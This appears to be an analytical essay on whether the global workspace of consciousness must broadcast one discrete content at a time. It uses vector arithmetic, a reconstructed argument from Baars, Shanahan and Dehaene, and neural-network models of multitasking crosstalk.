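# Why a global broadcast might need one discrete winning content

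## What a global workspace broadcasts

Global workspace theory tries to explain how some of the information in a brain becomes consciously accessible, meaning available for speech, memory, reasoning and deliberate action, while most of it does not. The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed it in 1988. In 1998 the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene, Michel Kerszberg and Jean-Pierre Changeux recast it as a hypothesis about particular neurons, called the global neuronal workspace. Dehaene later developed this version with Changeux and the neurologist Lionel Naccache. In both versions a limited shared channel, the workspace, makes its contents available to many specialised processes at once. Many proponents add that the channel carries only one content at a time.

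According to the theory, the brain has separate fast circuits for tasks such as recognising a face, parsing a sentence and keeping one's balance. These circuits run in parallel and without awareness, but a circuit with a useful result has no ready-made connection to every other circuit that might need it. Dehaene and Naccache (2001) describe the workspace as a common "communication protocol" that gives such circuits access to each other's results. They think at least five kinds of system must take part: perception, movement, long-term memory, evaluation (judging whether something is good or bad for oneself) and attention.

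Suppose a walker at dusk sees a long thin shape across the path that may be a rope or a snake. The answer affects how the walker takes the next step, whether they warn a companion, and what they remember about this bend. The processes behind movement, speech and memory are each a consumer, meaning any process that receives the broadcast and does something with it. The broadcast's content is what it represents, for example that the thing on the path is a snake. "Rope" and "snake" are rival contents because the shape cannot be both, while "snake" and "on the path" are compatible.

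Before the shape can reach the consumers, it has to compete with other candidates, such as birdsong, a sore heel and the thought of dinner. Attention strengthens some signals and weakens others. *Qu'est-ce que la conscience et quels sont ses mécanismes cérébraux ?* (Dehaene, 2026) still introduces the workspace with an early computer model that performed the Stroop task, in which a person sees the word "blue" printed in green and has to name the ink colour. The model's workspace neurons amplified the colour processor and suppressed the word processor, so the less habitual answer, "green", won.

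Candidates can also cooperate. In *Global Workspace Dynamics*, Baars, Franklin and Ramsoy (2013) trace the design to a speech recognition program that the computer scientist Allen Newell and colleagues built around a shared "blackboard". Many incomplete sources of knowledge competed and cooperated on it to identify ambiguous sounds, and the program recognised nearly 1,000 spoken words. The result goes everywhere because nobody can know in advance which process will need it. Baars and his co-authors compare the broadcast to a fire alarm, which everyone hears and each person interprets according to where they are standing.

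In the neuronal version of the theory, a content enters the workspace through ignition. Mashour, Roelfsema and colleagues (2020), in *Conscious Processing and the Global Neuronal Workspace Hypothesis*, define ignition as the sudden, coherent and exclusive activation of the workspace neurons that code for the current content, while the rest are inhibited. Ignition depends on a loop in which workspace neurons that respond to a signal amplify activity in the processor it came from, and the processor's stronger output keeps those neurons active. Dehaene and Naccache simulated a minimal version in 2001, with a chain of processors, one of which shared such a loop with a distant workspace. A short burst of input travelled down the whole chain but activated the workspace only weakly and briefly. A slightly longer burst produced strong, long-lasting activity in the loop. Experimenters have since reported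 a comparable jump in human brain activity.

The definition of ignition combines two properties, and a workspace could conceivably have either without the other. Ignition is "sudden", meaning a content enters the workspace abruptly, and "exclusive", meaning no other content is present at the same time. Several contents could each enter abruptly and then coexist, or a single content could strengthen and fade gradually with no others present.

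All of this concerns access to information. Researchers still disagree about whether access is the same thing as experience, the felt quality of seeing a snake. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, hold that being conscious of something is nothing more than its entry into the workspace. The philosopher Ned Block and the neuroscientist Victor Lamme have suggested that strong sensory activity that never reaches the workspace may be a form of experience without report. People on either side can ask how many contents a broadcast can carry, but the answer would not settle their disagreement about experience.

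### The broadcast as a sum

A vector is a list of numbers, such as the activity of each workspace neuron relative to its resting rate. Dehaene treats the pattern of active workspace neurons as a vector that defines the conscious content. Vectors can also describe the artificial networks behind chatbots. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), by Gurnee and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, describes a model's internal state as one long vector composed of simpler vectors for specific concepts.

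So let each possible content have its own vector cᵢ, of length 1, and let aᵢ, zero or positive, be the strength at which that content is present. The broadcast is the sum

w = Σ aᵢcᵢ

and every consumer receives the same w. To find out how strongly content j is present, a consumer takes the dot product of w with cⱼ: it multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. This operation is the readout. Writing it out gives

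w · cⱼ = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(cᵢ · cⱼ), with the sum running over every i other than j.

If the content vectors are at right angles, every product in the second term is zero and the consumer recovers aⱼ exactly. Otherwise, its reading also includes part of the other contents. This is one source of crosstalk, in which a message meant for one process corrupts another that shares its pathway.

Two neurons are enough for an example. Let the snake vector be cₛ = (0.6, 0.8) and the rope vector be cᵣ = (0.8, −0.6). Their dot product is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, so they are at right angles. A broadcast with 0.7 of snake and 0.3 of rope is w = (0.66, 0.38), which matches neither vector. Both strengths can still be recovered from w, because its dot product with cₛ is 0.396 + 0.304 = 0.7 and its dot product with cᵣ is 0.528 − 0.228 = 0.3.

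The effect of a mixed vector depends on how a consumer reads it as well as on the vector itself. Instead of reading each content vector separately, a movement process might use a single reading vector, such as cᵣ − cₛ, where a positive result means "step over it" and a negative one means "step back". A pure rope gives +1 and a pure snake gives −1, but an equal mixture gives zero, so the process would do neither. A speech process that read cₛ and cᵣ separately would find two candidates in the same broadcast and could report a tie.

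The dot product is the weighted sum that a textbook model neuron computes before applying its threshold. It is a simplification, since real consumers of a broadcast, in brains or in language models, do more with their input, but it is enough for working out what "one discrete content" could mean.

### Five kinds of broadcast, three claims

The plainest case is one content at full strength, w = cₛ. The walker's workspace carries "snake" and nothing else.

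The workspace might hold the same content at partial strength, w = 0.4cₛ, which points in the same direction as cₛ but is shorter. A broadcast is graded if the workspace allows any strength between absent and full. The 0.4 could represent a dim view of the snake, mild alarm at it, or low confidence that it is there, and the arithmetic would be the same in each case.

A broadcast can contain several compatible contents at once. If cₚ stands for "on the path" and cₜ for "thin", the broadcast w = cₛ + cₚ + cₜ contains all three at full strength, without conflict.

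A blend combines rival contents into one message, such as w = 0.5cₛ + 0.5cᵣ, where cₛ represents a snake and cᵣ a rope. A sum of compatible contents has the same mathematical form. The rivals differ from compatible contents because an object can be thin and a snake, but not a rope and a snake. Some of the systems that receive the broadcast also have to act as if one particular rival were true.

Finally, the broadcast could carry explicit probabilities, such as 60 per cent snake and 40 per cent rope. *If perception is probabilistic, why doesn't it seem probabilistic?* (Block, 2018) distinguishes two kinds of representation that could do this. A probabilistic representation of red represents redness at some place and attaches a probability to it, such as 0.7. A representation of a probability represents the probability itself, for instance that there is a 0.3 chance that something is red. The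 two can be combined, as when a physicist is 90 per cent sure that a particle's chance of decaying is 10 per cent.

A probabilistic representation would use the strengths as probabilities, w = 0.6cₛ + 0.4cᵣ. This is the same kind of vector as a blend, and it differs from a blend only if consumers treat the strengths as odds and use them to weigh a bite against a detour. A representation of the probability would be a new vector q, present at full strength, that means "60 per cent snake, 40 per cent rope". This keeps the snake and rope contents from mixing, but q is useless to a consumer that cannot read it.

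People who say that the workspace holds one discrete content may be making any of three claims about these cases: only one aᵢ is above zero at a time, a content is either in or out with no intermediate strength, or no broadcast mixes rival contents.

| Broadcast | One content? | All-or-none strength? | Free of blending? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snake, full strength: cₛ | yes | yes | yes |
| Snake, partial strength: 0.4cₛ | yes | no, if 0.4 is below the entry level | yes |
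| Thin snake on the path: cₛ + cₚ + cₜ | no, unless a scene counts as one | yes | yes |
| Half snake, half rope: 0.5cₛ + 0.5cᵣ | no | no, if 0.5 is below the entry level | no |
| "60 per cent snake, 40 per cent rope": q | yes | yes | yes |

The phrase "entry level" is there because the strength claim has a strict and a loose form. In the strict form, aᵢ is 0 or 1. Dehaene and Naccache, in their 2026 commentary, defend the loose form, in which contents in the workspace may vary in intensity but their presence should be all-or-nothing. aᵢ is then either zero or above some threshold, where it can vary. For example, alarm at the snake can be strong or mild, but the snake can't be only slightly in the workspace.

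Evidence for one of these claims is mostly not evidence for the others. Even if an experiment showed that every content enters with a jump, the workspace might still hold four contents at once, or even two rivals, each at full strength (cₛ + cᵣ). An experiment could also show that rivals never mix without settling whether a lone content can be faint. The only implication is that having a single content rules out blending, since if only one aᵢ is above zero, there is no second content for it to blend with. The absence of blending does not imply that only one aᵢ is above zero.

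Proponents disagree about how much can be conscious at once. Baars and colleagues think that sources compete until a winner-take-all coalition emerges, and that conscious contents are internally consistent because mutually exclusive broadcasts would degrade each other. Yet they also put the capacity of a conscious moment at one to four unrelated items. Dehaene holds that only one mental object can be processed consciously at a time and that any other has to wait.

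### What counts as one content

The number claim also depends on how we list the contents. If we define a new vector for the thin snake on the path, g = cₛ + cₚ + cₜ, then the broadcast is w = g, one content at full strength. Only the list has changed, not the workspace or any consumer. We can also turn one content into several by splitting "snake" into a head, a coil and a pattern of scales. Without some principle for drawing up the list, almost any broadcast could count as one content.

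Workspace theorists group features into larger units. In Baars and colleagues' account of seeing a coffee cup, colour, texture and reflectance lie over the object like transparencies over a map, and the winning coalition represents the whole cup. Their limit of one to four applies to unrelated items, so a cup with all its properties presumably counts as one item.

In 2026, Gurnee and colleagues estimated that the workspace-like part of Anthropic's language model Claude can hold about 25 active concepts, which seems hard to reconcile with a single content. Dehaene and Naccache replied that the figure may be too high because the method counts words, many of which are redundant and several of which may describe facets of one object or scene. They suggested that the whole set might best be understood as a single "state of mind". They added that further analyses found a small number of coherent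 ideas, typically one or two in each layer of the network and around six in total.

This is a reasonable reply, but it needs a rule for grouping that does not depend on the answer one hopes to get. The obvious rule, counting whatever can be true together as one content, would make the number claim redundant, because "only one content" would just mean "no rivals" and a workspace with 500 compatible facts would pass. A more demanding rule is to count as one content whatever enters and leaves the workspace together. If "snake", "thin" and "on the path" ignite together and vanish together when a shout distracts the walker, they are one content. If the shout removes "on the path" but leaves "snake", they were at least two. An advantage of this rule is that the number claim could turn out to be false.

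Regrouping helps less with a blend. We can define h = 0.5cₛ + 0.5cᵣ and call it a single content, but the movement process that read zero before will still read zero.

The message "probably a rope" is a harder case, though it is arguably one content by any of these rules. It can enter and leave as a unit. It is consistent, since a thing can be probably a rope without being half a rope. It can also be fully present, since the walker may have no doubt that the shape is probably a rope. Speech and memory can use the message as it stands, but movement cannot, at least not directly, because some further step must turn it into walking on, stopping or going round. A workspace could therefore satisfy all three claims, with one undiluted and unblended message at every moment, and still not have settled whether there is a snake on the path. This kind of broadcast leaves commitment, which is settling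 on one of the rivals, to the consumers.

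## The argument for a single winning content

A message such as "probably a rope" can reach every consumer without settling the choice between rope and snake. The claim that the workspace must settle that choice before it broadcasts therefore needs an argument. The theory's main texts each give part of one. Baars requires consistency, the computer scientist Murray Shanahan requires a common purpose, and Dehaene's group describes a mechanism that keeps competing contents out.

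### Why contradictory messages take turns

Baars (1988), in *A cognitive theory of consciousness*, asks the reader to picture an auditorium full of experts who must solve a problem that none can solve alone. Each speaks a different technical jargon, and they communicate by writing on one large blackboard. Their messages cannot all go on the board at once, because they will often contradict each other. So the experts compete for the board, or form coalitions to put up a joint message.

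Baars derives two further properties from this requirement of consistency. Messages that cannot be unified have to be posted one after another, which makes consciousness serial. And because whatever is on the board keeps other messages off, the board's capacity is limited.

His evidence for consistency includes a distorted room designed by Adelbert Ames. Its far wall is a trapezoid, but it looks rectangular from the viewing position. When someone walks along that wall, they seem to grow and shrink because the viewer's visual system treats the room as regular. If the viewer then throws a ping-pong ball against the wall, the room starts to look crooked and the person's height looks constant. Viewers never see a regular room and a person of constant height together. They still see a whole scene with many contents, so the example supports a ban on contradictory contents better than a limit of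 one content.

Contradictions seem to do no harm outside the workspace. According to *In the Theatre of Consciousness* (Baars, 1997), several meanings of an ambiguous word can stay active unconsciously for a few tenths of a second before one becomes conscious. "Set" means one thing after "tennis" and another after "tools", and readers rarely notice its other meanings.

Baars's 1988 explanation for why the board is different is that a message needs at least tacit cooperation from its audience, and comes down if it meets strong opposition. In a more technical version, each specialist adds activation to a displayed hypothesis or subtracts it, and the hypothesis fades if its total drops too low or an alternative gathers more. Neither version concerns experts misreading two simultaneous messages or acting at cross purposes. *Global Workspace Dynamics* comes closest to that concern with its later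 remark that mutually exclusive broadcasts would degrade each other.

Baars's argument from consistency to limited capacity has a gap. He writes that a consistent message must exclude "irrelevant or contradictory messages", but birdsong is irrelevant to the snake without contradicting it. In another of his examples, a speech sound in the left ear competes with the sight of a glass falling on the right, because the two conflict in location and content and cannot fuse into one consistent event. Yet a person can speak on the left while a glass falls on the right. Baars's real test is whether messages can merge into one, and many compatible contents fail it too.

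His second reason for the limit is that there is only one "system as a whole", so if all its components must be able to receive the same message, only one message can go out at a time. This doesn't follow. Every consumer can receive the same vector w even if w contains several contents, just as every listener to a radio bulletin receives both the news and the weather.

Baars found it hard to decide whether more than one consistent message could enter the workspace within a single cycle of about 100 milliseconds, and he assumed one "for the sake of simplicity". On that assumption, our impression of being conscious of several things at once comes from looking back over several cycles. He later wrote that only one consistent content can be dominant at any given moment, which allows for weaker ones at the same time.

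### A shared code and a shared purpose

Shanahan (2005) says in *Global Access, Embodiment, and the Conscious Subject* that all the processes in any workspace must be able, at least potentially, to understand the messages, and that they must serve a shared purpose.

He compares the workspace to a rural radio station that broadcasts news its listeners phone in. A caller who has seen an accident can't say "this car" or "over there", because the other listeners are somewhere else. The caller has to name the road and the town. Messages between processes in one brain can be less explicit because the processes share a body and senses. If a cat walks into the room, any of them can send or receive a message about it without having to specify which cat.

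The common remit matters more for the argument about winners. Shanahan points out that a competition can have a winner only if all the competitors are judged by the same criterion. For an animal, that criterion is relevance to keeping its body intact and well, and the animal can act on it only by moving that body's muscles. A body can't move in two directions at once. Where there is no common remit, disagreement may be harmless. If the radio station reports that a storm is possible, the farmer can bring in the hay and the innkeeper can leave the tables outside without either making a mistake.

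Shanahan holds that a broadcast can have more than one content, and that a workspace that broadcasts A and broadcasts B also broadcasts "A and B". He was replying to the philosophers Tim Bayne and David Chalmers, who had drawn on a 1960 experiment by George Sperling. Sperling briefly showed people three rows of four numbers, removed them, and only then said which row to report. People recalled 3.3 of the four on average, whichever row he picked, but only 4.5 of the twelve when he asked for everything. Bayne and Chalmers took this to mean that people had access to each row without access to the whole. Shanahan argues that the detail of all three rows need never have been in the workspace together. An unconscious visual buffer could have supplied the requested row and then faded before the others reached the workspace.

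The rule about "A and B" is a clearer reason to require consistency than the audience's cooperation is. Broadcasting "snake" and "on the path" together produces a richer message, but broadcasting "snake" and "rope" about the same object produces a contradiction that no consumer can sensibly use. This assumes that consumers treat the combination as "and". If a consumer treated it as "or", the message that the object is either a snake or a rope would be true and useful.

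### The argument in five premises

These pieces can be assembled into an argument:

1. Every consumer receives the same message.
2. Consumers cannot reliably separate the contents of a mixed message.
3. Rival contents call for incompatible uses.
4. Consumers that each have to resolve a mixture for themselves will diverge, with some settling on one rival and some on another.
5. Selecting one rival before the broadcast is the only way to prevent this, or the cheapest.

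Therefore the broadcast must carry one discrete content.

Suppose a walker on a path at dusk sees something that could be a snake or a rope, and the workspace broadcasts both interpretations with equal weight to the systems for movement, speech and memory. If the movement system then responds to "snake" and the speech system to "rope", the walker leaps backwards while telling a companion that it's only a rope. If the workspace had selected "snake" before broadcasting, the walker would have leapt backwards and warned the companion about a snake.

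Premise 1 appears in all the texts, since it is more or less what "broadcast" means. Premise 3 is almost stated in them. Baars describes messages that contradict each other, Shanahan describes a body that can't go two ways at once, and little more is needed than to combine these points.

Premise 2 is mostly reconstruction. Its closest textual support is the remark about broadcasts degrading each other. Shanahan's similar-sounding requirement that messages be intelligible concerns whether consumers can interpret the code. A consumer that can interpret the code perfectly might still be unable to separate two superimposed messages. Whether it can separate them depends on the channel, and formal models of crosstalk can specify the conditions.

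Premise 4 is also a reconstruction, and Baars's work can be used to argue for or against it. In 1997 he described a globally broadcast message that each member of the audience interprets locally, which is how a divergence could begin. But consumers also interpret a clear message locally, and it is usually sent so that they will, as when "snake" makes the legs stop and the voice call out.

An illustration from the 1988 book supports the other side. It uses the rhyme "I scream, you scream, we all scream for ice cream". The workspace displays an unbroken string of sound in which the same syllables can mean "I scream" or "ice cream". Specialists in vocabulary, grammar and meaning offer guesses, correct one another and eventually agree. Baars says the architecture is designed for this kind of problem, in which nobody knows beforehand which specialist will resolve an ambiguity. The example does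 not refute premise 4, because Baars calls the dialogue slightly fanciful and the string is a single pattern of sound, not a mixture of two readings. But it suggests that consumers need not resolve an ambiguity alone if they can reply.

As for premise 5, Baars, Shanahan and Dehaene all have candidates compete before the broadcast, but they describe this arrangement more than they defend it against alternatives. *What triggers explicit awareness in implicit sequence learning?*, a later work that summarises the theory, comes closer to a defence. It states that coherent interaction with the environment requires serial output, so some mechanism must select the most relevant information. This is a good reason to select at some point before the muscles act, but it doesn't yet explain why the selection should happen before the broadcast.

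Baars had trouble with the order of events. A message needs support from other processes to enter the workspace, but it seems to need a broadcast to gather that support. He suggested that there might be a series of workspaces, each more global than the last, so that a message could gather support as it moved up. Alternatively, broadcast might come before selection. Every candidate message would get global access, too briefly for the person to report it, and would stay only if enough processes supported it.

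The list also depends on the assumption that divergence does harm. Shanahan's common remit justifies that assumption for a single animal, but it would not do so for a radio audience.

### What the premises rule out

If all five premises are true, they count against both the blend 0.5cₛ + 0.5cᵣ and the sum cₛ + cᵣ, where snake and rope are both at full strength. They do not count against broadcasting "thin", "snake" and "on the path" together, because these contents don't call for incompatible uses and so premise 3 does not apply. Consumers might still misread the combination, for instance by attaching "thin" to the path, but a better code or fewer contents at once could fix that without limiting the broadcast to a single content.

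The premises also do not address partial strength. The broadcast 0.4cₛ contains only one content, so there is nothing to separate and no rival to choose. Extending the argument by supposing that consumers have different thresholds would support only the strict form of the all-or-none claim, which allows no strength between 0 and 1, and Dehaene and Naccache do not defend that form. If movement responds to snake content above 0.3 and speech only to snake content above 0.5, then a strength of 0.4 will stop the walker without producing a word about snakes, which is a kind of divergence. The loose form allows this divergence too, because strength can still vary above the entry level and two consumers' thresholds may both lie there.

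Even for rivals, the conclusion is stronger than the premises justify. If the message contains 0.9 of snake and 0.1 of rope, a speech process that names the stronger candidate will say "snake". A movement process that subtracts the snake value from the rope value will get −0.8 and trigger a step back. The two consumers agree, although the message contains both rivals. Consumers can disagree only if the candidates are close in strength or the consumers weigh them differently. Premise 4 therefore requires a clear margin between the candidates, and reducing the loser to zero is just the way to make that margin as wide as possible.

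Carrying one content at a time doesn't guarantee agreement either. A workspace could broadcast a pure "rope" and, 100 milliseconds later, a pure "snake". The movement system might act on the first message and the speech system on the second. Baars allows for such alternation, since he thinks people can consider contradictory ideas in turn and that conscious indecision can last for hours. For the consumers to agree, a content would have to stay in place long enough for all of them to use it, or they would have to wait for a signal that the contest was over.

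So the argument is an objection to leaving a choice unresolved, which a single discrete message such as "probably a rope" can do just as a mixture can. It supports only the narrower conclusion that when consumers have to act together, they need the choice between rivals settled clearly enough that they all take it the same way.

### Exclusion without contradiction

Dehaene's group argues for one content at a time without relying on any of premises 2 to 5. *A neuronal model of a global workspace in effortful cognitive tasks* (Dehaene, Kerszberg and Changeux, 1998) argues that workspace neurons are so interconnected that only one representation can be active among them at any moment. Several can coexist in the specialised processors outside the workspace, where connections are local. Dehaene and Changeux (2011) argue that ignition inhibits the workspace neurons that don't represent the current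 content, so a second ignition can't begin while the first lasts. They therefore predict strict seriality. In February 2026, Dehaene still taught that only one coalition of processors feeds the workspace at any moment, although a coalition might deliver several compatible contents.

A representation that excludes all others can still vary in strength. In the 1998 model, only one workspace representation is active at a time. Signals that track alertness raise the amplitude of its activity when something novel or emotionally relevant happens, and the amplitude falls during routine work.

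Baars noticed that wiring alone could produce a single winner. He suggests replacing the blackboard with a megaphone for each expert, connected so that turning on any one of them turns off all the others. Only one expert can then be heard, even if they all agree.

The two explanations make different predictions. If contradiction keeps other contents out of the workspace, a conscious "snake" should exclude "rope" but could share the workspace with birdsong. If blanket inhibition keeps them out, "snake" should exclude both, unless the birdsong becomes part of the same pattern of active neurons. Some of Baars's evidence favours inhibition. He claims that any conscious or effortful event interferes with any other, to the point that noticing one star in the night sky makes it harder to control a few muscle fibres in the thumb at will. Baars uses this to argue that conscious information spreads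 very widely. But seeing a star does not contradict moving a thumb, so if he is right about the interference, contradiction cannot be its main source.

The resources needed for a broadcast are another possible explanation, but they are a reason to broadcast rarely and have little bearing on how much each broadcast should contain. Baars says that global broadcasting uses a lot of resources and that a system should hand a problem to one specialist whenever it can. If so, putting three compatible contents into one broadcast might even save resources.

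The 1998 simulation suggests a further explanation based on learning. When the network had to switch from reading colour words to naming the ink colour, its workspace went through one pattern of activity after another for about 30 trials. Each wrong answer weakened the connections among whichever workspace neurons were active. If two patterns had been active together, a wrong answer would have weakened both, even though one might have been right. Testing one hypothesis at a time makes it easier to tell which one failed, whether or not they are rivals.

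### Necessary, useful or just true of brains

"The broadcast must carry one discrete content" can mean three things, and they need different evidence.

The strongest claim is that any broadcast, in any system, has to work this way. A single counterexample would refute it, and premises 2 and 5 each have one. Premise 2 fails whenever the content vectors are at right angles and each consumer reads them separately, as in the earlier case where 0.7 of snake and 0.3 of rope were both recovered exactly. The "only way" in premise 5 fails if all the consumers follow the same rule, such as "take the stronger candidate, and treat a tie as a snake". If they all read the same message accurately, they will reach the same answer with no selection beforehand. The simulation by Dehaene and colleagues includes a case of selection after the input has arrived. When the task was to read the word and ignore the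 ink, both inputs reached the naming units, and the stronger word pathway won there. This settled the conflict without a winner in the workspace, although the network had only one response to give, so there was no risk of divergence.

A more modest reading is that a single winner is good design under some conditions. According to the premises, these are that contents overlap in the shared code, consumers read the code crudely or by different rules, they have too little time to exchange information, and they share one body that is harmed if they disagree. It then makes sense to choose one content centrally rather than have each consumer choose separately. Under other conditions, a central choice discards information that a consumer could have used, such as how likely it was that the snake was there. This reading allows for degrees, and one can test it by building systems with and without a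 central choice and comparing their errors and resource use.

The third reading is that the human workspace in fact carries one content at a time. Inhibition might produce this result even if every premise after the first were false. The result also would not show that the design is good, since brains may have inherited the wiring behind it for other reasons.

Descriptions of the fact vary, too. *The evolutionary origins of the Global Neuronal Workspace in vertebrates* describes conscious experience as singular and sequential, but also as carrying a small number of items at any moment. *Concurrent brain responses to separate auditory and visual targets* states that simultaneous events often compete for the frontal and parietal network thought to form the workspace. It adds that people can sometimes process two tasks in parallel, especially when the tasks differ greatly in operations and content,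 and that this parallel processing may extend into the network itself. If it does, exclusion is less strict than Dehaene and Changeux predicted, and weakest between contents that have little in common. Crosstalk between similar messages would explain that pattern more easily than a switch that turns every other message off.

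## Crosstalk when messages share a channel

Premise 2 of the argument, that consumers cannot reliably separate the contents of a mixed message, can be true only under some conditions. The most exact statement of those conditions comes from research on multitasking, specifically on why people can do so few demanding tasks at once. In its models, a task is a route through a network from an input to an output, and crosstalk arises when two routes use the same units.

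In a classic experiment published in 1975, Shaffer found that people learned fairly quickly to repeat aloud the speech they heard while typing a text they saw. But typing the speech while reading the text aloud remained virtually impossible, even after long practice. Both pairs of tasks used the ears, eyes, voice and hands. In *On the Rational Boundedness of Cognitive Control*, Musslick, Saxe and colleagues explain the difference by the codes each task uses between perception and response. Repeating speech needs only a code for the sounds of words, and copying text needs only a code for their spelling. Dictation and reading aloud each need both codes, so doing them together would require each code to represent two different words at the same time.

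### A Stroop network with two outputs

The Stroop task becomes a multitasking problem if a person has to name the ink colour aloud while pressing a button for the colour the word spells. In *Multitasking versus multiplexing*, Feng, Schwemmer and colleagues (2014) describe this as almost impossible, and a very small network shows why.

Let +1 stand for red and −1 for green. The network has two inputs, ink and word, and two outputs, voice and hand. Its middle layer has one unit that copies the ink and one that copies the word. Each unit sends its value to both outputs with a weight of 1, because at other times the person needs to read the word aloud or press a button for the ink color. Each output adds the values it receives and responds "red" if the sum is positive and "green" if it is negative. Control signals can switch whole units on or off, but not single connections.

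Now show the network the word GREEN printed in red ink.

| Tasks switched on | Ink unit | Word unit | Voice receives | Hand receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the ink | +1 | off | +1, correct | off |
| Press for the word | off | −1 | off | −1, correct |
| Both at once | +1 | −1 | +1 − 1 = 0 | +1 − 1 = 0 |

Each task works when run alone, but when both run at once, each output also receives the signal intended for the other, and neither can respond. Running the tasks one at a time removes the error completely.

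The size of the error depends on the weights and the input. Reading is more practised than colour naming, so models of the Stroop task give the word a stronger path to the voice. With a weight of 1.5 on that path, the voice receives 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 and wrongly says "green". With a weight of 0.4, it receives +0.6, which is weaker than it should be but still gives the right answer. If the input is the word RED in red ink, both outputs receive +2 with the original weights, so the crosstalk strengthens two correct responses.

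Naming the ink color aloud and pressing a button to identify the word share no input or output. They interfere because a third task, reading the word aloud, connects the input of the button task to the output of the naming task. Musslick and colleagues call this functional dependence, and they use structural dependence for tasks that directly share a set of units. For example, naming the ink color and reading the word aloud share the units that produce speech.

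Crosstalk disappears if the middle layer has a separate unit for each of the four tasks. The ink-naming unit connects only to the voice, and the word-pressing unit only to the hand. With both switched on, the voice receives +1 and the hand −1. This design needs twice as many middle units, and the difference grows as the network gains inputs and outputs.

However, the shared middle layer still holds both contents intact. When both tasks are on, its state is the vector (1, −1), and a voice that used the reading vector (1, 0) would recover the ink exactly. The voice uses (1, 1) because the same connections have to serve both ink naming and word reading. The error in this network therefore comes from the voice's fixed readout. A control signal that changed the readout to suit the task would prevent the error just as well as taking turns does.

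### How many tasks can run at once

Feng and colleagues used simulated networks of 10 to 1,000 tasks to test whether collisions are rare in large systems such as the brain. Each task linked a pair of input units to its own pair of output units, and each input pair also fed the outputs of some fraction of the other tasks. A control signal between 0 and 1 set the strength of each task, and any number of these signals could be on at once. An optimisation program found the settings that gave the best overall performance. The researchers counted a task as running if its control signal was at least 0.5.

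Without overlap, every task could run at once. When each task overlapped with 20 per cent of the others and the overlapping signals conflicted three-quarters of the time, performance was best with 17 tasks running in a network of 100 and only about 20 in a network of 1,000. In a second version, each task accumulated evidence until it reached a threshold, and the program maximised the rate of reward. Fewer than 14 of 1,000 tasks could then run at once. Running slightly more or fewer tasks than the best number made performance considerably worse, and running too many hurt it more than running too few.

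A rough calculation shows why size helps so little. Suppose that any overlap, in either direction, stops two tasks from running together. With 20 per cent overlap, two random tasks are compatible with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Every pair in a set must be compatible, and a set of 20 tasks contains 190 pairs, while a set of 40 contains 780. A bigger network has more sets to choose from, but the chance that a set is compatible falls much faster as the set grows. On these assumptions, the largest compatible set has about 13 tasks in a network of 100 and about 22 in a network of 1,000. The calculation ignores overlapping signals that happen to agree, so it comes close to the simulated figures partly by luck.

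The argument depends heavily on the 20 per cent figure, and the evidence for it is weak. Feng and colleagues cite two maps of connections between areas of the macaque cortex, which give 15 and 23 per cent. But two areas can be connected without any two tasks interfering with each other.

Graph theory gives a more general way to count how many tasks can run together. Each task is a dot, and a line joins two dots if their tasks interfere, either directly or through a third task. The largest set of dots with no lines between them is called the maximum independent set, and its size is the number of tasks that can run at once. In the Stroop network with a shared middle layer, every pair of the four tasks interferes, so only one task can run at a time. With separate middle units, two can run together.

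This measure predicts how many tasks trained networks can perform at once. Petri, Musslick and colleagues (2017), in *Universal limits to parallel processing capability of network architectures*, trained 480 small networks on between 4 and 30 tasks, one task at a time. They compared each network's activity during each task alone to work out which tasks should interfere, then used the resulting graph to predict how many tasks could run together. The predictions almost perfectly matched the largest number of tasks that each network could perform at once with 90 per cent accuracy. The graph treats interference as all-or-none, although it came in degrees in these networks, but this simplification seems to have made the predictions only slightly less accurate.

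Petri and colleagues also found that the largest possible set grows in proportion to the size of the network, which looks like the opposite of Feng and colleagues' result. The results differ because Petri and colleagues fixed the average number of other tasks that each task interferes with, while Feng and colleagues fixed the percentage, so that a task overlapped with 2 others in a network of 10 and with 200 in a network of 1,000. Whether a large system avoids the limit therefore depends on whether each task interferes with more tasks as the system grows.

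Even where the maximum number of compatible tasks grows in proportion to the network, it may be of limited use, because the situation may call for tasks outside the largest compatible set. Being able to hum and scratch an ear at the same time doesn't help a walker who has to step back and shout. Petri and colleagues calculated how many tasks from a randomly chosen set could run together on average, and this number grew far more slowly than the network.

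In *A Graph-Theoretic Approach to Multitasking*, Alon, Cohen and colleagues (2016) proved a worst-case limit on how many tasks a network can run together. Any network with n inputs and n outputs, each with d connections, contains a set of n tasks, no two sharing an input or output, of which at most about n/√d can run together. Quadrupling d halves that bound. The limit is stricter in networks with more layers, where paths have more places to cross.

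Yet they also show that some very densely connected networks contain a set of n/2 tasks that can all run at once. Capacity therefore depends on how the overlap is arranged as well as how much there is. Musslick and colleagues found the same when they checked every possible network of a few small sizes. Capacity was highest when most of the overlap fell on a single output and lowest when it was spread evenly.

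### Why networks share representations

Separate pathways prevent crosstalk, but Musslick and colleagues argue that a network learns faster when its tasks share pathways. For example, when several tasks use the same representation of ink colour, practising one improves that representation for all of them.

For a simplified network, they derive the relation

t² ∝ kQ/M

where t is the number of training rounds needed to learn all the tasks, Q is the largest number of tasks that can run at once, M is the number of tasks that use the same kind of input, and k depends on the learning rate, the strength of the associations and the standard of performance required. Suppose that four tasks use each kind of input. A network that can run all four kinds of response at once then takes twice as long to train as one that can run only one at a time, because Q has gone from 1 to 4 and t grows with its square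 root.

To test whether sharing causes the faster learning, they trained more complex networks whose starting weights made the tasks' representations more or less alike. When the tasks used the same input features, networks that started with more sharing learned faster but were worse at multitasking. When the tasks had 80 per cent of their features in common, or none, early sharing did not clearly speed up learning but still made multitasking worse. So the benefits of sharing outweigh its drawbacks only when tasks have a lot in common. In a further simulation, shared representations also made new tasks easier to learn.

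Training can reduce the sharing. Networks that practised only single tasks developed very similar middle-layer activity for tasks with the same input (average correlation 0.77). When networks spent 80 per cent of their practice running several tasks at once on conflicting inputs, the correlation fell to 0.34 and multitasking improved, although the networks took longer to learn the single tasks. Multitasking practice on inputs that agreed had much less effect. That makes sense, because crosstalk between signals that agree produces little error for training to correct.

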